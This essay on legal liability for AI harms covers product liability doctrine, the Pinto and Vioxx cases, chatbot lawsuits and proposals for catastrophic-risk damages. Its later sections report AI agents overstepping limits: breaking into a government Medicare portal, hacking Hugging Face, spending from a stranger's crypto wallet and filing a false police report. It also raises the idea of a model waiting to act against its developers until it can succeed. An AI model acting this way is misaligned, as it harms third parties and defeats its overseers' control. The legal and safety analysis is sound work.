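A developer cannot recall a model that strangers have copied, but people injured by the model may still be able to sue. The prospect of paying damages can delay a release even if nobody ever sues. In the earlier weekly model, if a product will be useful for 26 weeks and its maker collects the whole benefit, a maker that pays for none of the harm earns most by releasing at once. Its best wait is about three weeks if it pays for half the harm, and about eight weeks if it pays for all of it, which is also the best wait for everyone else.

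### What an injured person has to prove

Product liability in the United States is mostly state law. The injured person has to show that the defendant sold a defective product and that the defect caused an injury that did real damage. In 1963 California's Supreme Court ruled that a man hurt by a faulty power tool did not have to prove that its maker had been careless. Most other states then adopted this rule, known as strict liability.

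A product has a *manufacturing defect* if it departs from its own design, like a Ford Lightning with a bad battery cell. It has a *design defect* if the design itself is unreasonably dangerous, as with General Motors' ignition switch. It has a *warning defect* if the maker fails to tell users about a danger they could not be expected to know about. Every copy of an AI model is the same, so manufacturing defects should rarely matter, though a lawyer could try arguing that a model has such a defect if its behaviour departs from its developer's published rules.

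Courts usually judge a design by a *risk–utility test*, which weighs the danger against the product's usefulness and the cost of making it safer. In many states the injured person must also show a *reasonable alternative design*, a change that was feasible at the time of sale and would have reduced the danger at an acceptable cost. California is easier on plaintiffs. Since 1978 they have been able to win there by showing that a product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or that its design caused the injury, unless the maker proves that the design's benefits outweighed its risks.

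A plaintiff who says a company released a model too early has to explain what waiting would have achieved. If another month of testing would have exposed a fault that the developer knew how to fix, the plaintiff can point to the repaired model as the alternative design. If nobody knew how to fix the fault, the plaintiff has to argue that the company should not have sold the model at all, and courts seldom accept that argument.

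### The Hand formula

In 1947 the federal judge Learned Hand decided a case about a barge that had broken loose in New York Harbor and sunk. He wrote that whether its owner had been careless depended on the cost of a precaution (*B*), the probability of an accident without it (*P*), and the size of the loss (*L*). The owner should take the precaution if

*B* < *P* × *L*

Suppose a month of extra testing would cut the chance of a $10 billion accident from 3% to 2%, saving an expected $100 million. A lab that skipped the testing would be careless if the delay cost $60 million, but not if it cost $150 million. Only the one-point reduction counts, because testing would not remove the other 2%. The cost of delay should also include what customers lose by waiting. The formula is for *negligence*, or failing to take reasonable care, but the risk–utility test weighs much the same things.

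A company cannot defend itself just by showing that its rivals are equally careless. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1932 case, also decided by Hand, about tugboats without working radios. Few tugs carried them, but a radio was cheap compared with the cargo that a storm warning could have saved, so the owner was liable. The paper argues that voluntary AI standards already have some legal force, because a court can use them to decide what reasonable practice is. If a company breaks its promises under the September accord, those promises might therefore be used against it in court.

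The difficulty with AI is estimating *P*, the probability of harm. Tug owners knew roughly how often storms came, but experts' estimates of the chance that a new model will cause a catastrophe can differ a hundredfold, and a jury would have to choose between them.

### The Ford Pinto

The best-known use of this arithmetic is a 1973 Ford memo that estimated what the country would gain if manufacturers prevented fires caused by leaking fuel.

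| | Number a year | Value of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burn deaths | 180 | $200,000 | $36.0 million |
| Serious burn injuries | 180 | $67,000 | $12.1 million |
| Burned vehicles | 2,100 | $700 | $1.5 million |

The change would cost $11 for each of 12.5 million cars and light trucks, or about $137 million. Its benefits came to about $49.5 million. Because the cost exceeded the benefits, the change was not worth making under Hand's formula.

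In 1977 the magazine Mother Jones published a Ford memo in an article about the Pinto, a small car whose fuel tank could burst when another car hit it from behind. In the version of the story most people remember, Ford calculated that paying for the deaths would be cheaper than spending $11 a car to prevent them.

The law professor Gary Schwartz showed in *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991) that Ford had sent the memo to NHTSA to argue against a proposed rule on fuel leaks when vehicles roll over. The memo did not deal with rear-end collisions or estimate what Ford would have to pay victims. The 12.5 million vehicles were a year's sales by the whole industry, and the $200,000 for a life was NHTSA's own figure.

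The memo did not decide the famous lawsuit either, because the judge kept it from the jury. The case arose from a crash in May 1972, when a Pinto stalled on a California freeway and another car hit it. The fuel tank burst. The driver, Lily Gray, died of her burns, and her 13-year-old passenger, Richard Grimshaw, was badly disfigured. The jurors heard that the tank had failed in Ford's own crash tests, and that improvements costing about $15 per car would have protected it at the speed of this collision. In 1978 they awarded Grimshaw about $2.5 million in compensation and $125 million in *punitive damages*, which punish a defendant and deter others. The judge cut the punitive damages to $3.5 million, and an appeals court upheld the result in 1981.

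Schwartz's correction removes the most notorious document from the case against Ford, but it does not clear the company. The memo's conclusion also depended on putting a low value on a life. The US Department of Transportation now uses more than $13 million, or about $1.9 million in 1973 dollars. At that value, preventing the deaths alone would have been worth about $340 million, well above the change's $137 million cost.

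The case showed manufacturers, as Schwartz also discusses, that jurors may be appalled to learn that a company weighed the cost of a precaution against the lives it would save, even though the law calls for this. The economist Kip Viscusi later found that mock jurors punished a carmaker more heavily if it had done such an analysis. AI companies have written a great deal about how dangerous their models might be. If lawsuits lead them to write less, their engineers and regulators will have less information about those dangers.

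### Whether an AI model is a product

George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026) explains that if a chatbot is a product, it falls under a developed body of law that some call "highly punitive". If it is a service or a form of speech, the injured person usually has to prove carelessness and may also face a free-speech defence.

The leading American ruling came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of talking to invented characters on the chatbot app Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google. Character Technologies argued that strict liability did not apply because its chatbot was software, not a tangible good, according to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*.

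In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case proceed. American courts don't generally treat ideas or words as products. They have refused, for example, to hold the publisher of Dungeons & Dragons strictly liable for what players did. But a Florida court had treated the Lyft app as a product when a man hit by a Lyft driver blamed the app for distracting the driver. Garcia objected both to what the characters had said to her son and to design choices, such as the lack of age checks and the characters' human mannerisms. Conway held that Character.AI was a product so far as the claims arose from defects in the app rather than the ideas expressed in it.

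The judge also let Garcia continue her claim against Google as the alleged maker of a component. When a car part is faulty, its supplier can be liable alongside the carmaker. A frontier developer whose model runs inside another company's app could face the same kind of claim, particularly if it helped integrate the model into the app.

Judge Conway was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. FIRE, a free-speech group, complains in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* that she gave the question only a cursory analysis. The law professor Eric Goldman wrote in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that early wins like this one may give plaintiffs "false hope". The ruling decided only that Garcia could try to prove her case. Character.AI then settled (Stan, 2026, *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*), so no appeals court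 reviewed it. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) describes the ruling as part of a trend of courts extending to AI an approach they first took with social media.

Conway's line between design and expression will be hard to draw for a language model, because the model's design shows mostly in words. A 1991 case suggests where the difficulty will arise. A federal appeals court rejected a claim by two people who had needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms, holding that the book's contents were not a product. But the court distinguished the book from aeronautical charts, whose makers had been held strictly liable, because a pilot uses a chart as a tool, much like a compass.

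A chatbot can resemble either a book or a device. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes a suit by the parents of a woman who died after ChatGPT allegedly drew up a schedule for reducing her anti-seizure medicine. OpenAI could compare the schedule to an error in a medical book, while the parents could compare it to a faulty dosing device. The book comparison does not work for an agent that breaks into somebody's computers, because the agent has acted and not just provided information. Product liability law may therefore fit AI better as models act more on their own.

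### The ChatGPT cases

The first prominent case against OpenAI concerned Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who killed himself in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued that August. Their *First Amended Complaint* claims defective design and failure to warn, each under both strict liability and negligence, so they could still win by proving negligence even if the court decides that ChatGPT is not a product.

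The Raines answer the demand for an alternative design by alleging that OpenAI had technology that blocked users who asked for copyrighted material, and chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025)). This is a good argument because the company had already built the technology and could afford it. But refusing to reproduce a song is simpler than deciding when to end a conversation with somebody in despair, who may have nobody else to talk to. A jury would have to consider the people a cut-off might harm as well as those it might save.

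OpenAI replied that the chatbot had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times and that he had experienced suicidal thoughts for years before using it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). The company also blamed misuse and cited the limits on liability in its terms (Malik, in *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit*). Makers generally have to allow for foreseeable misuse, which weakens the misuse defence, because a company with hundreds of millions of users can foresee that some will be suicidal.

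On February 3, 2026, a California judge grouped the Raines' suit against OpenAI with 11 others and paused them all until a single judge took over (Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026)). OpenAI supported the grouping, but the Raines, whose case was older than most, opposed it. The lawyers who requested it noted that appeals courts had decided hardly any cases about harm from chatbots. On December 1, the families still did not know whether they could hold OpenAI legally responsible (KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026)).

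OpenAI is fighting three suits in a Florida federal court over a mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. It still argues that ChatGPT "can't be considered a product", according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. It also argues that a chatbot is not liable when a criminal uses factual information it supplied. If courts accept the second argument, they will probably excuse a developer whose model gives accurate help with a weapon, which is one of the harms that most worry people about frontier models.

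A jury verdict from outside AI may matter more than any of these rulings. In March 2026 a California jury found that Meta and YouTube had negligently designed addictive features that harmed young users, according to SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*. The verdict rested on negligence, so the jurors did not have to treat a platform as a product.

### Laws that would settle the question

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Member states have until December 9, 2026, to put it into national law, and it covers products that reach the market after that date.

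The directive also deals with several problems that American plaintiffs face. If a company refuses to hand over relevant evidence, the court presumes that its product was defective. If a claim is likely to be right but the case is so technical that proving it would be excessively difficult, the court can also presume that the product was defective or that the defect caused the harm. While a maker controls a product, it stays responsible for faults that its updates introduce and for failing to supply safety updates. It cannot use contract terms to escape liability to people its product injures.

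Under the directive, victims can recover for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and loss of private data. Businesses can't recover their losses under it, and it exempts free open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. Kierans and colleagues note that the EU abandoned a companion proposal on AI liability in early 2025.

In the United States, Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would define AI systems as products under federal law, let individuals and attorneys general sue developers over defective designs and missing warnings, and stop developers from using their terms to take away users' rights. Congress has not passed it. In the autumn of 2026 a bipartisan group of senators called for civil and criminal liability for makers and users of advanced AI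 (Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*).

The SAFE AI draft in the House has a narrower clause that, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. The Hugging Face hack fits that description almost exactly, and under the clause the victim would not have to argue about whether an unreleased research model is a product that anyone sold.

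### Suits that do not depend on a product

Governments have mostly avoided that argument by suing over what AI companies say. On October 14, 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, mainly alleging that it falsely claimed its products were safe (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). Florida had sued in June. Iowa added a separate count over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents, so at least one state is trying to hold the company liable for what it did before release.

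The Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, has subpoenaed both OpenAI and Anthropic. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that Anthropic disclosed its subpoena in the prospectus for its share sale. The agency usually cannot fine a company for a first offence of this kind, but it can order the company to change its practices and seek penalties if the company disobeys.

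In a suit filed on November 12, Public Citizen and three other groups go much further, asking a San Francisco court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX from developing more advanced models. They rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets a court forbid unlawful or unfair business practices before they do more damage. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists unauthorised acts by the companies' agents, including a false report to the Philadelphia police, and quotes the companies' leaders on the danger of their own technology.

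The groups must first show that they themselves lost money or property, which this law has required of private plaintiffs since 2004. A judge may also hesitate to halt an industry based on forecasts. But the companies' own executives made those forecasts, so the companies would struggle to dismiss them as absurd.

### Whether existing law is enough

The chatbot cases give some support to Huang's view that existing law is enough, because lawsuits have already changed products. Character.AI stopped minors from holding open-ended conversations with its characters about a year after Garcia sued. OpenAI published a list of safeguards it hoped to improve the day the Raines filed their case. AI companies also have their own money at risk. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case, and its insurance did not cover all of it, according to Sellers.

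But these improvements all came after the harm, and courts move much more slowly than companies. The Pinto verdict came six years after the crash, and Ford had stopped making the car by the time the appeal ended. OpenAI removed GPT-4o, the model in the Raine case, from ChatGPT in February 2026, long before any trial. An executive deciding whether to release a model next month may reasonably expect to be selling several newer ones before a jury considers a case about it.

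Existing law also deals poorly with rogue agents. The main federal hacking law punishes people who break into computers intentionally or knowingly, and OpenAI did not mean its agents to attack anyone. Product liability generally covers injuries and damaged property but not purely financial losses, which make up most of the harm from a hack. The victim might still win by proving negligence. Criminal law has been a weak threat even to carmakers. In 1980 an Indiana jury acquitted Ford of reckless homicide over three more deaths in a Pinto.

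Contracts can limit claims by customers. In 2025 OpenAI's terms capped its liability at the greater of $100 or what the customer had paid in the past year. American courts have been reluctant to enforce such limits against injured consumers since 1960, when New Jersey's Supreme Court refused to let Chrysler use one against a woman hurt in her new car. Courts are much more willing to enforce them between businesses, so a hospital or a bank that loses millions because of a faulty model may recover very little.

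Warnings in the terms of use can also help a developer defend itself in court. A radio host sued OpenAI because ChatGPT had invented an accusation against him, and the company pointed to its warning that the model makes things up (Ballard Spahr, 2024). OpenAI won the case in 2025, partly because of its warnings.

People who never used a model have not agreed to its terms. Car law took decades to protect bystanders like them. In 1916 a New York court let a driver sue Buick even though he had bought the car from a dealer, and in 1969 California extended strict liability to bystanders. Now the estate of Suzanne Adams, an 83-year-old woman killed by her son, is suing OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT. The son killed himself after killing her, and his estate has filed a separate federal suit, which a judge allowed to continue in April (Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit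 over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026)).

When a person commits violence, the developer can blame that person. In the Florida State case, OpenAI says it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Nuclear power law is stricter. Kierans and colleagues point out that a plant's operator remains liable for what intruders do if its security was inadequate, and they would treat AI companies the same way.

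Even a willing court may not know what to demand of a developer. If every model on the market can be jailbroken, a plaintiff will struggle to show a design that can't be. Congress or a regulator could decide how much resistance to jailbreaking is enough for all developers, whereas a jury decides only the case in front of it, and the next jury may disagree. If a model makes a common problem slightly more common, plaintiffs will also struggle to prove that it caused any particular case.

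### Losses too large to pay

Liability deters a company only up to the amount it can pay. Suppose a lab worth $300 billion has a model with a 1% chance of doing $1 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $10 billion, but the shareholders can lose no more than the lab is worth, so their expected loss is $3 billion. Spending $5 billion on a precaution that removed the danger would therefore be worthwhile for society but not for the shareholders. Economists call a company that can't pay for all the harm it might cause *judgment-proof*.

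Anthropic's prospectus warns investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* (Zeballos-Roig, 2026) reports that no single insurer may have the capacity to cover such an event. According to Platkin LLP's complaint, an amended version of the prospectus from November says that even the whole insurance industry together might be unable to cover it.

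Insurers could do some of a regulator's work, because an insurer that expects to pay for accidents has reason to inspect its customers and charge careless ones more. However, according to EconoFact, insurers lack reliable data on AI losses and fear those losses could be enormous. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* says cyberattack insurance took about 20 years to mature, and even then insurers had no good way to verify how careful their customers were.

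In the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, Congress limited the nuclear industry's liability for an accident to the insurance available to it, which is now about $16 billion. Victims can count on receiving that much quickly, but as Kierans and colleagues observe, the cap does not limit the damage. For AI, a cap without strict inspection would further reduce developers' incentive to prevent the largest accidents, which is already too weak.

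### Weil's proposal

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, wants courts to make AI developers pay for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he notes that nobody can collect damages after a disaster that bankrupts the company or kills the plaintiffs. But a model capable of such a disaster may cause a smaller accident first. In that smaller case, Weil would have the court add punitive damages for the uninsurable risk the company took, even if it acted without malice. He would also make developers of advanced AI strictly liable, as the law already does with people who use explosives, and require them to carry insurance.

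Suppose releasing a model carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe, which is an expected loss of $1 billion. Suppose it also has a 1 in 50 chance of causing a smaller accident that the company can pay for. To make the company feel the whole risk, the court in the smaller case should add

$1 billion ÷ (1/50) = $50 billion

At the time of release, a 1 in 50 chance of paying $50 billion is an expected cost of $1 billion, which equals the expected harm to everyone else. The company therefore has a reason to spend up to $1 billion on removing the danger, even though nobody could make it pay for the catastrophe itself. This is a clever answer to the judgment-proof problem, and the only one product liability offers.

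Weil's proposal requires a jury to estimate the chance of something that has never happened. If the true chance of the catastrophe is one in a million, the right award falls from $50 billion to $500 million, and well-informed experts' estimates of that chance differ by at least a factor of a hundred. The Supreme Court has also said that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation. If the smaller accident did $100 million of damage, Weil's $50 billion award would be 500 times that amount. Congress might avoid the limit by passing a statute, but ordinary courts probably could not.

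The proposal also depends on getting a warning. Some dangers will probably cause smaller accidents first, as when agents escape from a test and hack one company before they hack a thousand. But if a model waits until it can succeed before acting against its developers, there would be no earlier incident for a court to punish. A company facing a $50 billion award for a minor incident would also have a strong reason to conceal it, so Weil's scheme would need much wider reporting duties than California's.

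Dean Ball, a policy writer who has advised the Trump White House on AI, objects to relying on the courts at all. He thinks judges and juries would make AI policy unpredictably, one case at a time, and has proposed protecting developers from liability suits if they meet standards set by approved private bodies. This would give companies clearer rules, but it would also protect a company from lawsuits if the standard it met was later recognised as too low.

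Cristian Trout agrees with Weil about the problem but would collect the money earlier. In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024), he proposes that the government insure developers against catastrophes and charge each of them a compulsory fee, based on a survey of experts about how risky its models are. The developer would pay whether or not a smaller accident happened. The fee would still depend on a guess about the chance of disaster, but the government could correct a bad guess the next year, whereas a company that lost $50 billion because of a bad guess might go out of business before anyone could correct it.

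## Tracing harm to a product when the harm is diffuse

Trout's scheme would not require anyone to show which model had hurt whom, but a court would. Huang relies on existing law because companies that ship unsafe products face civil and possibly criminal liability, as Dina reports, but a company is not liable for harm that nobody can connect to it. A crash is usually easy to connect to a car, but connecting a heart attack to a painkiller, or depression to a chatbot, may be impossible in any single case, even when statisticians are sure that the product does harm.

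### Why a car crash is traceable

A car crash happens at a specific time and place, and the police usually write a report on it. Every American car since the 1981 model year carries a 17-character identification number that investigators can use to find out who built it, where and in what year. Almost all new cars also have a data recorder that saves the speed, braking and throttle position for several seconds before an impact. Engineers can take the wreck apart. Since 1975 NHTSA has kept a record of every crash on a public road that kills someone within 30 days, so it can check whether one model is involved in more deaths than its rivals.

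Investigators can still miss a link, as they did for years with General Motors' ignition switch, but the evidence was still there to find. An engineer working for a dead driver's parents compared the switch from the driver's car with a newer one and found that GM had changed the part.

Cars also do harm outside of crashes. Researchers at MIT and Harvard estimated in 2015 that the extra pollution from Volkswagen's rigged diesels would cause about 59 early deaths in the United States. No family can know that it lost someone this way. Volkswagen still agreed in 2016 to pay up to $14.7 billion, because regulators could prove that the cars broke emissions limits without having to prove that the exhaust had killed anyone.

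### The probability of causation

Suppose 500 people in every million get a certain illness each year, and a product with a million users raises their risk by 20%. Then 600 of its users get it each year. The product caused 100 of those cases, and the other 500 would have happened anyway. If nothing distinguishes the 100 from the 500, the chance that the product caused any one user's illness is 100/600, or about 17%.

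The *relative risk* is the risk among people exposed to a product divided by the risk among similar people who were not, which here is 1.2. The *probability of causation* for one exposed victim is

(relative risk − 1) ÷ relative risk

In an American civil case, the plaintiff has to show that the product more likely than not caused the injury. On statistics alone, that requires a probability above one half, which means a relative risk above 2. Makers therefore pay too little when a product's effect is weak and too much when it is strong. At a relative risk of 1.2, all 600 users who fell ill lose, and the maker pays nothing for the 100 illnesses it caused. At 2.5, 1,250 users would fall ill and in principle all of them could win, although the product caused only 750 of the illnesses.

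The 600 users lose even though the evidence of harm is strong. With 500 cases expected, chance alone would rarely move the total by more than about 45, so it almost certainly doesn't explain 600. A court could be confident that the product had hurt about 100 of the people suing and still have to reject every claim.

The formula assumes that the product only adds cases. If it caused 150 and prevented 50, there would still be 600 victims, but the chance that it caused any one case would be 25%. This matters for a chatbot that comforts some lonely people and makes others worse. If it prevented as many suicides as it caused, the suicide rate would not change.

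### Vioxx

More than 80 million people took the painkiller Vioxx, which Merck sold from 1999 to 2004. A trial whose results reached the FDA in June 2000 found heart attacks in 0.5% of patients on Vioxx and 0.1% of those on naproxen, an older painkiller. *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?* recounts that people at first explained the gap by supposing that naproxen protected the heart. The label carried no warning about heart attacks and strokes until April 2002.

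The trial that led Merck to withdraw Vioxx in September 2004 was designed to test whether the drug prevented growths in the bowel. Bresalier, Sandler and colleagues report in *Cardiovascular events associated with rofecoxib in a colorectal adenoma chemoprevention trial* that 1,287 patients took Vioxx (rofecoxib) and 1,299 took a placebo. Forty-six patients on Vioxx had a heart attack, a stroke or a similar event caused by a blood clot, compared with 26 on the placebo. Adjusted for patients' time in the trial, the relative risk was 1.92. The difference appeared only after 18 months of treatment.

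Two months later David Graham, an FDA drug-safety official, gave the Senate Finance Committee an estimate of 88,000 to 139,000 extra heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths in the United States (*Testimony of David J. Graham, MD, MPH, November 18, 2004*). *FDA's Drug Safety System Fails to Protect Public*, from the Union of Concerned Scientists, quotes his comparison with "two to four jumbo jetliners" crashing every week for five years, and gives his highest figure for deaths as 55,000. The comparison also counted people who survived, and 55,000 deaths over five years would be about 210 a week, closer to one airliner. All these numbers come from applying measured risks to the number of users, and nobody has a list of the victims.

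*Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data* (Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of extra cardiovascular events worldwide at potentially 1.3 million. That figure is probably far too high, because it applies the excess seen in the trial to all 80 million users, many of whom took the drug only briefly.

Regulators depended on doctors and patients to report suspected side effects. Moslemzadeh and colleagues say such systems miss more than 90% of serious reactions and are particularly bad at spotting common ones. In the British records they studied, the average patient with a heart attack, stroke or heart failure was 74 years old. A doctor who sees a heart attack in a patient that age has little reason to suspect a painkiller. Thalidomide was easier to catch because the limb defects it caused were otherwise rare.

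The researchers then tested whether comparing patient records would have worked better. They first checked whether each patient was more likely to have been taking Vioxx in the three months before the event than in earlier periods. This gave a clear signal two years after the drug went on sale in Britain, but the method may exaggerate a new drug's risk, because growing use means more patients will be taking it in any later period. They also compared these patients with similar Vioxx users who had stayed well, which gave a signal after three years. In both tests, the researchers had the advantage of knowing which drug and which harm to look for. Even so, a signal after three years would have come more than two years before the withdrawal.

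Graham had compared users of different painkillers in an American health insurer's records, in *Risk of acute myocardial infarction and sudden cardiac death* (2005). The estimates imply very different chances that Vioxx was to blame for one patient's illness:

| Comparison | Relative risk | Probability of causation |
|---|---|---|
| British records, current users against past users | 1.18 | 15% |
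| British records, each patient against their own past | 1.83 | 45% |
| Bowel trial, Vioxx against placebo | 1.92 | 48% |
| American records, high-dose Vioxx against a similar drug | 3.58 | 72% |

A patient on a high dose might pass the test, but most others would not. The trial's estimate of relative risk is also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.19 to 3.11, which corresponds to a probability of causation between 16% and 68%. A rule that rejects a claim at 1.92 and accepts one at 2.01 is hard to defend when both values fall well within that interval.

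Merck fought the early lawsuits one at a time and won most of those that reached a verdict. In 2007 it agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle most of the rest. Merck paid even though the relative risk was just under 2, perhaps because fighting thousands of cases before unpredictable juries is expensive even with a good defence. Plaintiffs who stayed in court could still lose on the statistics. In 2011 the Texas Supreme Court threw out one family's award because the family lacked reliable studies showing that Vioxx at least doubled the risk for a patient like theirs.

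### What the law does when nobody can prove the link

Courts have been most inventive when the product was clearly to blame but the maker was unknown. From the 1940s to 1971, American doctors gave pregnant women a synthetic hormone called DES to prevent miscarriage. Some of the women's daughters developed a vaginal cancer so rare in young women that doctors in Boston could link it to DES from only eight patients. But about 200 companies had made the drug, and decades later few daughters could find out which company's pills their mothers had taken.

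In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), California's Supreme Court let a woman whose mother had taken the drug DES while pregnant sue companies that together had sold a substantial share of it. Each company would pay a share of the damages equal to its share of the market, unless it proved that it had not made the pills her mother took. Under this rule, called *market-share liability*, a company with 10% of sales pays for about 10% of the total harm over many cases, which is roughly what it caused.

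Market-share liability works because every company sold the same drug. AI models differ in how easily people can misuse them, so dividing damages by market share would make a careful developer pay for harm caused by a careless one. Market-share liability also would not have helped most Vioxx patients, who knew the maker but could not show that the drug had caused their injuries.

Economists and some lawyers favour *proportional liability* for that problem, in which each victim recovers damages in proportion to the probability that the product caused their illness. In the earlier example, each of the 600 people would receive a sixth of full compensation, so the maker would pay the equivalent of 100 full awards, which matches the harm it did. The 100 people the product hurt would get far too little, and the other 500 would get money for an illness it did not cause. But this would still give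 the company much more reason to be careful than paying nobody would.

American courts have mostly not adopted proportional liability for injuries like these, but a British fund for nuclear workers with cancer uses something close to it. Since 1982 the fund has paid in full when the chance that radiation caused the cancer is at least 50%. Below that, payments fall in steps to a quarter of the full amount for chances of 20% to 30%, and to nothing for chances under 20%.

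Other funds use simple eligibility rules instead of requiring claimants to prove that the product caused their injury. To claim from the Vioxx settlement, people had to show that they had suffered a heart attack or stroke, had received at least 30 pills and had taken some shortly before the event. Such rules speed up payment, but somebody must first discover that the product is dangerous, and Merck funded the settlement only after years of litigation.

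Courts rely on epidemiology to trace diffuse harm to a product, and epidemiologists need data that the maker often holds. The published article on the 2000 trial of Merck's painkiller Vioxx left out three heart attacks among patients taking the drug. The journal's editors complained about the omission in 2005, and Merck said the heart attacks had happened after the cut-off date for the analysis. In 2007 Congress expanded the duty to publish trial results and let the FDA order new studies of drugs already on sale. It also told the agency to build a system for searching the records of at least 100 million patients, so that it could look for harm without waiting for a doctor to suspect it.

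### Agents that leave logs

Some AI harms can be traced about as easily as a car crash. On June 19, 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into non-public parts of an Australian government portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on documents tabled in parliament. OpenAI found the break-in while reviewing the records of billions of agent runs, and had documented it by August 12. On September 10 it emailed an agency address for tip-offs from the public. The agency's staff saw the email the next day and confirmed the weakness four days later. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived. OpenAI told the agency it had found no evidence that the agent saw patient records.

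OpenAI could identify which agent had entered the portal, when it had entered, and which files it had read. Few crash investigators get that much detail. But the evidence was on OpenAI's own computers, and the victim heard about it 12 weeks late.

In July, Hugging Face noticed an intrusion into its systems and reconstructed it from more than 17,000 recorded events. It still did not know whose model was responsible when it published *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on July 16. OpenAI (2026) identified the models as its own five days later. Hugging Face had no equivalent of the identification number stamped on a car, so it needed the maker to come forward.

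Once investigators have identified the maker, they can ask what it knew beforehand. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI on June 27 to suspicious activity by its agents, and the staff on call decided the test did not need to stop. OpenAI conceded in its technical report that some early signals could have led to a faster response. Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed the company over the breach, and other states have asked it to preserve documents. The case closely resembles that of General Motors, whose internal records showed when its engineers learned of the faulty switch.

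By mid-October OpenAI had disclosed 19 incidents of misbehaving agents. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reports that the four newest cases happened in June and that OpenAI did not learn of three of them until August or September. In one, a model found someone else's cryptocurrency wallet and spent money from it without permission. The owner could presumably see that money was missing, but would have had no obvious way to learn that an AI company's test was the reason.

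### Harm through a human misuser

When a person uses a model to hurt someone else, investigators have to find the person first and then the tool. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm from AI, has an entry on a 2025 campaign that sent more than 270,000 fraudulent emails posing as Australian welfare agencies. Security analysts said the attackers had used AI tools to write convincing messages, but the entry does not name them. A victim who lost money could not tell which developer to sue, or whether a badly written email would have fooled them too.

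Market-share liability would be a poor fit here. DES daughters could at least show that DES had caused their cancer, but fraud victims would struggle to show that AI caused their losses, because criminals sent fraudulent emails long before chatbots existed. If AI makes such fraud 20% more successful, its victims are in the same position as the 600 users above.

A developer that runs the model itself can sometimes trace harm back to it. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it believed were working for the Chinese state had used its programming tool Claude Code against about 30 organisations. The company had found them in its own records and closed their accounts. If the attackers had run an open-weight model on their own machines, its developer would have had no records to search.

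### Effects spread over millions of users

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. The estimate does not show how many of them the chatbot had helped or harmed, since many people talk to a chatbot because they are already in despair.

Chat transcripts can help individual families argue that a chatbot caused harm. The Raines know exactly what ChatGPT told their son, whereas a Vioxx patient's family had no record of the drug acting on his heart. A shocking transcript can persuade a jury that causation is much more likely than statistics on all users would suggest, but it can't show what the user would have done without the chatbot. Families with less dramatic transcripts have a much weaker case, and there may be far more of them.

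Effects on opinion are harder to treat as injuries. In an experiment published in Nature in December 2025, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about four points towards her on a 100-point scale. A shift of that size across a whole electorate could decide a close election. No voter could show that a chatbot had changed their vote, and it's unclear who could sue if it had.

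Researchers also disagree about the effects of AI on work. Erik Brynjolfsson and two colleagues at Stanford estimated in August 2025 that employment had fallen 13% for workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, relative to those in less exposed ones. Other economists suspected that higher interest rates and earlier over-hiring explained much of the fall. Even if the Stanford estimate is right, a graduate who never got an interview can't show that AI was the reason, let alone which company's model was involved. The law does not usually treat losing work to a better or cheaper competitor as an injury, so this harm may call for a political response rather than a lawsuit.

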